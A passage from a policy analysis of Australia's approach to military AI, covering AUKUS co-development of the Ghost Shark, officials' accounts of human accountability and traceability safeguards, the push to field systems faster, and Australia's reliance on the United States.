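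Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, use the term "choice architecture" for the conditions under which people make a decision, including which options they see, how quickly they have to choose and when they can intervene. In their introduction to a special issue of the Australian Army's journal, they also point out that AUKUS partners have different legal requirements and testing standards, and that joint development makes it harder to settle who is responsible.

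Australia can also influence the United States. Australian engineers and officers helped develop the Ghost Shark, and Anduril also built a prototype for the US Navy. Australia is better placed to insist on its own settings for this vehicle than for a finished American program.

*From hardware to algorithms*, by Veñegas, summarises an August 2026 interview in which two Australian officials, Paul Robards and Andrew Seedhouse, described several safeguards. They stressed that officers remain personally accountable and have the final say. The software is meant to rank options and let officers trace each one back to the source data. Experimental systems run on test ranges with physical limits on what they can do, while office software stays on isolated networks until it has passed security and other checks.

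Tracing a recommendation to its source is the most useful of these safeguards, but it only works if officers are allowed to see the source and have time to do so. A partner might share a target but withhold the intelligence behind it. Harvey adds that when a weapon's rules come from machine learning, engineers may be able to trace which rule it followed without being able to explain how the training produced that rule. He also notes that Australia has no dedicated range for testing AI at a realistic scale.

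### Speed, and reliance on Washington

When the government launched a new defence technology strategy in August 2026, Defence Minister Richard Marles said that countries able to "innovate faster and adopt new technologies more effectively" would have an advantage, according to Defence Connect's *Australia unveils 10-year defence innovation roadmap to accelerate future warfighting capability*. The department's page on the strategy, *2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy*, treats how quickly Australia fields autonomous systems and AI as a core part of being ready for war. Australia's position is close to Hegseth's, although Marles attributed it to lessons from recent wars and did not argue for accepting imperfect systems.

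Australia also has its own reasons. It has a small population and a very long coastline, and *Aligning for advantage* (2025), from the Canberra think tank ASPI, argues that the country cannot afford to expand its forces with crewed ships and aircraft alone. The government ordered its Ghost Shark fleet four months before the Pentagon's acceleration memorandum. The Perth USAsia Centre's *The 2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026) judges that the new strategy largely continues the 2024 version, with more money for uncrewed systems, missile defence and long-range weapons.

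The new strategy responds to Washington on who pays for defence. According to Laird, it acknowledges that the United States increasingly expects allies to rely less on American power, and describes allies as "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for defending Australia. But it also states that any effective military balance in the region "will require the presence and role of the United States", as quoted in The Strategist's *NDS 2026*. On AI, the March settings still treat the American-led Political Declaration of 2023 as a commitment to implement, two months after the Pentagon made speed its policy.

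The strategy defines self-reliance partly as the ability to defend Australia with limited support from allies. Harvey thinks it does not fully apply this idea to AI. Self-reliance in AI would require Australia to have its own training data, ways to protect that data, and software that no foreign company or government could withdraw. These would let an Australian headquarters keep working if American support stopped, but the commander with 90 seconds would still need an Australian rule for when to refuse.
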